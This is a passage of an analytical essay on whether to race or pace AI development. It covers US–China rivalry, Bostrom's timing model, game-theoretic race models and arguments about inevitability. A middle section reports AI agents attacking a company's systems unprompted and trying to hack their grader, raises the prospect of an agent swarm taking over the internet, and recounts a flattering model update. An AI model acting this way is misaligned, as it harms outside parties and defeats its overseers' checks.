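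American progress can also help China directly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, the US government was concerned in 2026 about reports that suspected Chinese hackers had gained access to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. If China can use or steal what American companies build, those companies may be speeding up the development of the Chinese capabilities they fear.

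### What would winning mean?

Bauschard, who teaches debating, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the rest of the argument is vague. Different countries could lead in model performance, cyberattack, robotics and the use of AI in factories. One country's model might score higher for a month without letting that country do anything new to the other. A lead in AI-driven drones, for example, also requires minerals, factories and trained soldiers. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify the capability, the size of the gap, how long it will last and whether the other side could defend itself.

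If winning only means staying a few months ahead, the race never ends. If it means gaining an advantage so large that China could never recover, China has a reason to act before the United States gets there, so trying to win this way could start the war it was meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

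In an interview with Steven Bartlett (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Tristan Harris said the people at the top of the industry are driven by the fear that if they don't get to AGI first, someone with worse values will, and they will be "forever a slave to their future". Harris objects that this reasoning assumes a rival could control the system it built. If American companies don't know how to control a superintelligence, there is little reason to think Chinese companies do. And if nobody can control it, it hardly matters which country builds it, because everyone loses.

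Amodei does consider this possibility in a passage from September that Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects would take risks that US companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily. So he thinks a Chinese lead would be bad whether or not China could control its AI. His argument still requires American companies to be much better than Chinese projects at preventing a loss of control, which is harder to believe of companies hurrying to stay ahead.

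The best reply to Harris is that AI can be militarily decisive well before it is uncontrollable. With a few months' lead in finding software flaws, a country could break into its enemy's power grid and weapons before the enemy had repaired the flaws. Even that short a lead might matter a great deal, and it would not require superintelligence. This gives the United States a good reason to keep up in cyber defence and military AI, but a much weaker reason to build systems that nobody knows how to control. The two efforts are hard to separate, though, when both involve the same general-purpose models.

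Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of losing control of AI, and on how bad a rival's victory would be by comparison. Suppose that racing raises the chance that the United States gets there first from 50% to 80%, but also raises the chance that the winner loses control from 10% to 20%. If losing control has a badness of 100 and a controlled Chinese victory has a badness of *x*, the expected harm is 10 + 0.45*x* without racing and 20 + 0.16*x* with it. Racing is better only if *x* is more than about 34, which means a controlled Chinese victory would have to be at least a third as bad as a catastrophe that might kill everyone. Some people think it would be that bad. But if racing raised the chance of losing control to 40%, *x* would have to be more than about 91.

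## Does every year of delay cost more than it saves?

Even a developer with no rivals might have reasons to hurry. The most common reason, which Barnett and colleagues share, is that AI could save people who are now dying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

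### How many lives does a year cost?

According to INED's *All countries*, a table based on UN projections, the world has 8.3 billion people in 2026 and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, or about 64 million deaths a year. Our World in Data gives 63 million for 2025. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to the deaths of 0.77% of the people alive, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Counting only existing lives, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.77 percentage points. For example, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save 83 million people on average, while the delay would lead to at most 64 million deaths.

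How hard this is depends on the size of the risk. If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the threshold falls to about 0.62 percentage points, because AI can save people from disease only if it doesn't kill them. Safety researchers would then have to remove only about 3% of the risk in a year. If the risk is 2%, they would have to remove more than a third of it, and if it is below 0.77%, even removing all of it would not justify a one-year delay. So two people who agree about the value of life can still disagree about delay if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

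Assuming that AI would prevent every death is optimistic. The time needed for clinical trials doesn't make delay less harmful, because even if cures arrive five years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year delays them by a year too. But the threshold falls if AI prevents fewer deaths or adds fewer years to people's lives, or if we also count future people.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
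|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death, and only existing people count | 0.77 percentage points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.39 points |
| AI would give each person who dies 10 more years, and extinction would cost each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI would prevent every death, but the 13 billion people born over the next century (at the 2025 birth rate) also count | 0.30 points |
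| Everyone who might live in the next billion years counts | 0.0000001 points |

The cost would also be lower if developers slowed only the most powerful general systems and kept using existing AI in medical research.

### Why Bostrom once put safety far ahead of speed

The tiny last figure in the table comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten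 million years.

This calculation ignores the other disasters that could strike while humanity waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the risk from AI. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of some other permanent catastrophe that AI would have prevented, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, rather than by a ten-millionth of a point. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, since they will die of something else if they wait too long.

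Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* includes a short section on people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway, and who see no loss in happy people never being born. For them, he wrote, speed matters as well as safety, because people alive today have to survive long enough to benefit.

### His 2026 case for moving quickly

Bostrom developed that section into a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only existing people and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do, since about 170,000 people die every day.

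He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is worth taking. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the cut-off is 33%.

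Few people propose never building it, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Suppose safety work shrinks the remaining risk at a steady rate *r*. If the risk today is *p*, and a person's yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. With Bostrom's values for *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400), the formula gives these delays:

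| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains little if safety work progresses very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is slow to moderate.

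Bostrom's model makes short delays look more harmful than they are because it assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year. He has to set that chance at 2.5% to get an average of 40 remaining years, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. That is three times the real number, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the risk from AI is 20% and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, deaths during that year offset about two points as well, so there is little reason to wait longer. At the actual death rate they offset about 0.6 points, and the best delay is roughly ten years instead of eight months. The error matters less for delays of several decades, because most people alive today would be old by then.

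Bostrom then adds complications. Waiting looks better if people care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. It also looks better if each extra year matters less to someone who already has many. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Haste looks better if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if the worst off are given extra weight, since people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait.

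His most elaborate models separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with their work. He supposes that progress on safety would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios the best policy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI sooner than developers otherwise would, then pause for a few months to a few years.

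The first half of this advice is much easier to follow than the second. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little time to pause just when AGI has become most valuable. If developers hurry and then can't pause, they lose both research time before AGI and the windfall after it. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

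### What the calculation leaves out

The paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. His other objection, which doesn't depend on that guess, is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the odds favour the operation, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble on their behalf.

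On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points. They argued that people alive now want their children to be happy and the world not to end, so a calculation for existing people should include those wishes. Bostrom replied that caring about one's children favours delay but caring about one's parents favours speed. He added that he would not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, and that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. This is true, but a critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Even counting only the next century's births cuts the break-even by more than half.

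Another commenter pointed out that superintelligence might do worse than kill everyone, for example by letting a few powerful people rule the rest forever. Technology that could keep people alive for 1,400 years could also make their misery last that long. If half of all failures ended that way, and a year of such misery were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the 97% cut-off would fall to about 65%. Others asked why Bostrom had not given more weight to other ways to extend life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but said it had been slow so far.

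Bostrom says in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned a matching analysis from the viewpoint of humanity's whole future, but that it "might never get done". One commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* (February 2026) with the words "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense.

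### Does waiting make progress more sudden?

A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power that could make AI progress sudden once a pause ends. Suppose the supply of AI chips doubles every year, and governments ban new training runs for two years while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, developers can train a model with four times the computing power of the last one, and nobody will have had the chance to learn what to expect from an intermediate model.

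Sam Altman used this idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. He wrote that many people at the company thought it would be safest to reach AGI soon and then move slowly to much more powerful systems. He expected an early start to leave fewer idle chips available for a sudden jump in capability and to make it easier for developers to cooperate.

But the ban in the example doesn't make any model arrive earlier. Developers get four times the computing power after two years either way, and safety researchers gain two years to work on the existing models. Governments could also make developers scale up in steps after the ban, or restrict chips as well as training. Even without chip restrictions, factories would probably make fewer chips if their best customers couldn't train new models. The argument is stronger against a very long ban. Bostrom warns that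 during one, algorithms could also keep improving until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware and nobody could control who had it.

Critics also point out that OpenAI went on to announce Stargate in January 2025, a plan with several partners to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Chips in constant use are not an overhang, but Altman's aim was slow progress after AGI, and a huge increase in computing power speeds up progress even if no chip sits idle. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that OpenAI published in September 2026 that the company had understood the importance of computing power by about 2017 and had sought much more of it than it first planned. OpenAI was therefore already committed to expanding when Altman made the argument.

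No pause has lasted long enough to test whether an overhang would cause a dangerous jump, but progress has sped up even without a pause. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. Fortune reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August. So an early start has not kept progress slow, though a later start might have made it speed up even more sharply. A pause today could also leave a larger overhang than one in 2023, because companies now have far more chips running their products and could switch some of them to training when the pause ended.

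### Does safety research need the newest models?

OpenAI also claimed in its essay that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Anthropic gave a similar reason for building leading systems. If the companies are right, stopping the development of capable models also stops some of the research that would make them safe.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares using them to study those dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Researchers could not have observed such behaviour in a 2023 chatbot. But they learned about it only after the agents had attacked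 a real company, and Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Safety research can need capable models without needing ever more capable ones. Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If "greatly" meant halving a 10% risk over two years, the delay would gain five percentage points and lose at most about one and a half. The argument used to justify speed in 2023 now supports slowing down. Amodei would benefit from a slowdown that also bound his competitors, but he would more obviously benefit from selling better models sooner.

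Amodei and Bostrom disagree about when extra time is most useful. Bostrom would hurry to AGI and study it there, while Amodei wants the time before models become that dangerous. Bostrom's plan makes sense if researchers can learn far more from AGI itself than from its predecessors, and can keep it contained while they learn. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that they can contain it.

A developer might also hope that AI agents will do safety research, so that faster AI progress brings faster safety progress. Fortune's report offers limited support for this. OpenAI's agents now do much of the troubleshooting for its researchers, but more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours still needed human help, and researchers rarely hand over high-level planning. The same agents speed up work on more powerful models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that safety progress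 had to increase relative to capability progress, and agents that double the pace of both would not change the ratio.

### Does gradual release help society adapt?

OpenAI also argued in 2023 that people adjust better to a series of small changes than to one enormous change. If a company releases each improved model, people can learn its benefits and dangers while the stakes are low, and governments have time to write rules. If the company kept its work secret until it had built AGI, everyone would have only one chance to get it right.

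Public use does reveal problems that developers miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. The episode shows that feedback works when a fault is visible and the company can reverse it. Neither was true of the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents in an internal test, not from a product the public had been learning to use.

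The argument supports releasing models in small steps, which a company can do slowly. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and a new generation of models appears every six months, four generations will appear before the law passes. Releasing models one at a time helps society adapt only if the gaps between releases are long enough for people to respond.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Pachocki's essay suggests that at least OpenAI's chief scientist thinks the time has come for such a change. He calls for "extreme caution" and worries that "no one is prepared" for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly.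 If he is right, more than three years of public releases have not prepared society for what comes next, though it might be even less prepared if OpenAI had kept its models secret.

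## Does believing that AI is inevitable make it so?

On The Diary Of A CEO, Tristan Harris argued that believing AI is inevitable helps make it so. If everyone who builds or funds AI thinks it is inevitable, he said, that "co-creates the inevitability". Still, when asked whether developers would reach AGI, he said he thought they would.

Beliefs can affect some events, but not others, such as the sunrise. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it, because depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money. Expecting AGI could likewise help bring it about if developers race because they expect their rivals to, if investors fund what they expect to succeed, or if the public stops resisting what it expects to happen anyway.

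### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose between holding back and racing. The table gives the first developer's payoffs, and the second developer is in the same position.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and otherwise prefers to race. If *p* is the chance that the other developer holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

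If each developer thinks the other is 75% likely to hold back, restraint has an expected value of 3 and racing 2.75, so both hold back. If an influential forecaster then announces that a race is coming, and each developer's estimate drops to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Both then race, as forecast, and each gets 2 instead of 4. A forecast of restraint would also have come true.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint, whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so changing those expectations doesn't change its choice. As the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 4, a developer needs more confidence that the other will hold back before restraint is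 the better choice. The required confidence is 80% at 3.5 and 100% at 4.

Some developers talk as if they were in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are weak evidence that they are in one, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to think it was willing to stop.

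The game that AI development resembles depends mainly on how valuable winning is and how bad losing control would be. Racing alone is more attractive if the winner gains a large and lasting advantage, and less attractive if there is a high chance of losing control, because the winner then suffers along with everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people who favour racing wrongly treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, overestimate the benefits of racing, and forget that it makes rivals more likely to race.

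The timing of the penalty also matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Against a safe rival, a company earns 2.4 from unsafe development and 1.0 from safe development. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 2.0 and 0.6. Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. The penalty comes only at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback, a risk that has built up over the game. A company that considers only the next round will always see a reason to race, even if racing is a mistake overall.

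A developer may also be able to race unnoticed for a while. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and examines when a state would gain more by breaking it. Suppose winning is worth 2, a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and both catastrophe and defeat are worth nothing. If others detect a violation quickly, the violator has about an even chance of winning, so breaking the agreement is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2, or 0.9. If slow detection raises that chance to 80%, breaking it is worth 1.44. Better inspection can therefore remove the incentive to break the agreement, even if attitudes toward AI stay the same.

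### A race that somebody has to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival.

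If capability varies over as wide a range as safety does, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so does making every team's capability public. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. A leader who sees a big lead can be more careful, but on average the added danger outweighs the added safety.

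The model assumes that AI is inevitable, so it can't test whether this is true. No team can decline to build AI, and one of them always wins. Each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the others do. The model also assumes that no team considers a disaster worse than a victory by its worst enemy. That is a strange assumption when the disaster might kill everyone, and it makes the teams more reckless than they would be if they feared extinction more than defeat.

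### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the last of these assumptions. They model two states, one of which may be ahead, that each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and causes a catastrophe for both. The authors measure the cost of that catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. They find four possible "worlds":

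- **Preemption:** both states race, because they fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in the assurance game.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because catastrophe would be so bad.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

If the two states are equally capable, the formulas give the following thresholds. A winner's advantage of 1 means the loser gets nothing, and an advantage of 0.7 means the loser gets 0.3.

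| Winner's advantage | Unpredictability of the winner (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if catastrophe costs at least | A state should pause whatever its rival does if catastrophe costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Belief matters only between the two thresholds. In the first row, when the loss from catastrophe is 2, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause. That minimum falls to 48% when the loss is 3 and 20% when it is 5. A state that takes the danger seriously can therefore pause even if it thinks its rival will probably race. In this range, persuading states that a race is inevitable could cause one, but so could persuading them that losing control wouldn't be so bad.

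Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. This would support Harris, but their formulas don't establish it. In their model, one of the two states always wins, so superintelligence never proves impossible. What they call technological uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict, which weakens the incentive to race because a burst of speed is less likely to decide the result. A state that "pauses" in the model can also still win, so a pause is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a halt.

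The 15% risk is also a judgement. The authors chose it after reviewing several surveys of researchers, some of which gave lower figures for extinction and higher ones for broader kinds of disaster. They acknowledge treating each country as a single actor and the race as a single decision, and they expect adding more countries would make a pause harder. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. A sceptic can still check the algebra and substitute other numbers.

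In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha used the model to criticise Amodei's proposals for pacing AI. He quoted Donald Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins", which corresponds to the maximum winner's advantage in the model. If the advantage were 0.7, a catastrophe would need to be only half as harmful (0.8 rather than 1.6) for a mutual pause to become stable. People who exaggerate the benefits of winning can therefore make a race more likely, even if they never call it inevitable.

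Sinha also argued that a laggard stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The model's results support this claim about the laggard's motives, but a laggard that falls further behind is less likely to win, so its racing is less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is about 12% if it races against an equally capable rival that pauses, and less than 3% if that rival is 0.3 ahead on the model's scale.

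### Rivals who can react

Real companies can change course when they see what a competitor is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

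Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing down to match it would lower their growth by five percentage points, so both do better by slowing down if racing exposes them to more than about a 5% risk of disaster each year. This model assumes the companies care only about profit. If they also cared about other people's deaths, a smaller risk would be enough to make slowing down the better choice.

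Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies in their model can punish a rival that speeds up, so it helps them to know who is cheating. If a rival can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before the others respond. Companies in Armstrong and colleagues' older model choose only once, so they can't react to one another, and information about who is ahead can be harmful. This difference explains why the two papers seem to contradict each other on whether information is dangerous.

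In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" who will never stop. In the version of their model where two sensible companies would both rather stop at once, the outcome depends on how much each trusts the other to be sensible. If each thinks the other is too likely to be crazy, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust they might stop immediately or never, and with high trust they are very unlikely to race forever. A sensible developer that says nobody will ever stop could therefore do real damage by giving rivals reason to treat it as a crazy type.

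More transparency doesn't always help here. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, although very fast detection removes that temptation.

### How expectations move money and effort

Moore's law is the standard example of a technological forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. The industry then turned his forecast into a schedule. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps of the materials and machines that each new generation would need. Suppliers could invest in equipment years before anyone ordered it, and a manufacturer that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had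 to keep to it too.

The belief that chips would improve on schedule helped engineers make achievable improvements sooner, but it couldn't overcome the physical limits of a design. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz. The chips overheated, and the fastest one Intel sold ran at 3.8 gigahertz.

AGI lacks such a precise target, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness helps attract money. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment when a product fails to appear. "Deep hype" promises the transformation of civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. Different investors can also read what they like into a vague technology, and its promoters can redefine it after a setback. A company that promises to make insulin has much less room for either. The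 money pays for research and makes the promised future look unavoidable.

This account of how a belief could sustain itself is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and based on statements by promoters of AGI. It doesn't measure how much investment resulted from talk of AGI and how much from systems that already worked. Investors might fund an AI company because it has paying customers. They also need a reason to choose a particular company, since they could be certain that AGI is coming and still lose everything by backing the wrong one.

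In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes a wider feedback loop of this kind. He argues that investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own champions. Other approaches to AI then lose money and staff, so the future "narrows to match the prediction". He also observes that, since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which he considers near enough to justify investment now and far enough away to postpone accountability.

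If he is right, though, belief in AGI existed for decades without producing it, and money and talent poured in only after language models had become impressive. Expectations probably sped up progress, as they did with chips, but the earlier decades suggest that expectations alone could not have produced it.

### Do people come to like what seems certain?

Psychologists have tested how people judge an outcome that they expect but can't control. Before the American presidential election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party, and gave them different odds of George W. Bush or Al Gore winning. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they were told he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him, but people with no party did not. In a second study, the researchers gave 203 students different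 odds of a change in tuition fees. The students also adjusted their opinions to fit the odds, but only when they had enough at stake.

The effect may depend on whether people think the outcome can still be avoided. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some people that a restriction, such as a lower speed limit, was certain to come into force, and told others that it probably would but might still be defeated. The first group became more favourable to the restriction, while the second became more hostile to it. If the same is true of AI, telling the public that AI is inevitable would weaken opposition, but telling them that it is very likely could strengthen opposition.

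In three field studies, Laurin (2018) compared people's views just before and just after an expected change took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new limits on smoking in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. People rationalised each change more in the days after it began than in the days before, so a change seems to affect people's views more once it has happened than while they merely expect it. Only one of the studies was preregistered, meaning the researcher had committed to the analysis in advance.

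These findings suggest an explanation for what Harris's friend heard. Believing that digital life is bound to replace biological life may lead developers to see the replacement as good. But unlike the people in the experiments, developers are responsible for the outcome, so their approval may come just as much from the need for comfort that Kulveit described.

None of these studies was about AI. A government sets a speed limit and the date it takes effect, whereas people disagree about what AGI is and whether it will arrive in their lifetimes. A direct test would give different groups the same description of advanced AI, tell one group that its arrival was certain and another that it depended on political choices, and compare their support for regulation and willingness to campaign.

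Pollsters have mostly asked what people fear and want, not what they think is possible. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute survey in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause. Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. The questions differed between polls, so the results can't establish a trend, although Roussel and colleagues take such figures as a sign that people increasingly fear losing control of AI.

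These answers also don't show whether people think AI can be stopped. Someone could support a pause and be sure it will never happen. The Pew Research Center came a little closer to measuring this in 2025, when it reported that more than half of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives. But a person can feel powerless as an individual and still think Congress could act.

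In an assurance game, people's beliefs about what others want matter as much as what they want themselves, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but that Americans on average guessed that only around 40% did. If people similarly underestimate how many others want to slow AI down, they may think slowing it is hopeless even if most people want to.

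### Does talk of inevitability narrow policy?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that deterministic stories about AI can crowd out moderate policies. They compare *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone; Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They argue that all three camps present the course of AI as predetermined, which leads people who fear extinction to call for central control, accelerationists to reject regulation, and some critics of present harms to see reform as futile.

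Their own reading of the texts partly contradicts this. MIRI's text calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI, and they write that DAIR does not treat AI as inevitable and thinks communities can refuse it. One text per camp is also a small sample, and the texts show what their writers assume, not what governments did as a result.

Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) studied official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four present AI as inevitable and disruptive. They describe a "lock-in" that creates pressure to earn returns on investments and fulfil promises. But the four countries were following different paths. Governments that agree AI is coming can still disagree about how to fund, regulate and use it, so the belief seems to limit debate about whether to build AI more than debate about how to do it. Bakiner (2023) analysed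 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found sharp disagreement about how far law can or should guide technology, so at least in that case, talk of inevitability had not ended the debate.

O'Sullivan thinks that people who warn of catastrophe also help to make superintelligence seem inevitable. If it is coming and could kill everyone, the companies that claim to understand it look indispensable, and public deliberation looks like a luxury. He complains that governments then focus on hypothetical systems rather than on people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose employers use algorithms to track their movements. His main American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. By his own account, the order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, so fear of future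 systems may have shifted its emphasis without excluding present harms.

His criticism fits developers who warn of disaster and keep building, but it fits campaigners for a ban much less well, because they have to believe that superintelligence can be stopped. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 asked for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", so the campaigners were hardly trying to keep the public out. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined the hidden assumptions in 81 papers on existential risk from AI, note that it remains highly contested whether AI could escape human control at all. That is a reason to question the campaigners' forecast. But like Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons, their forecast describes what will happen *unless* governments act, and people who make such forecasts usually hope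 that governments will prevent the outcome.

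## Can the pace of AI be chosen?

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if developers didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause. Musk launched xAI four months later, and Google released its first Gemini models in December.

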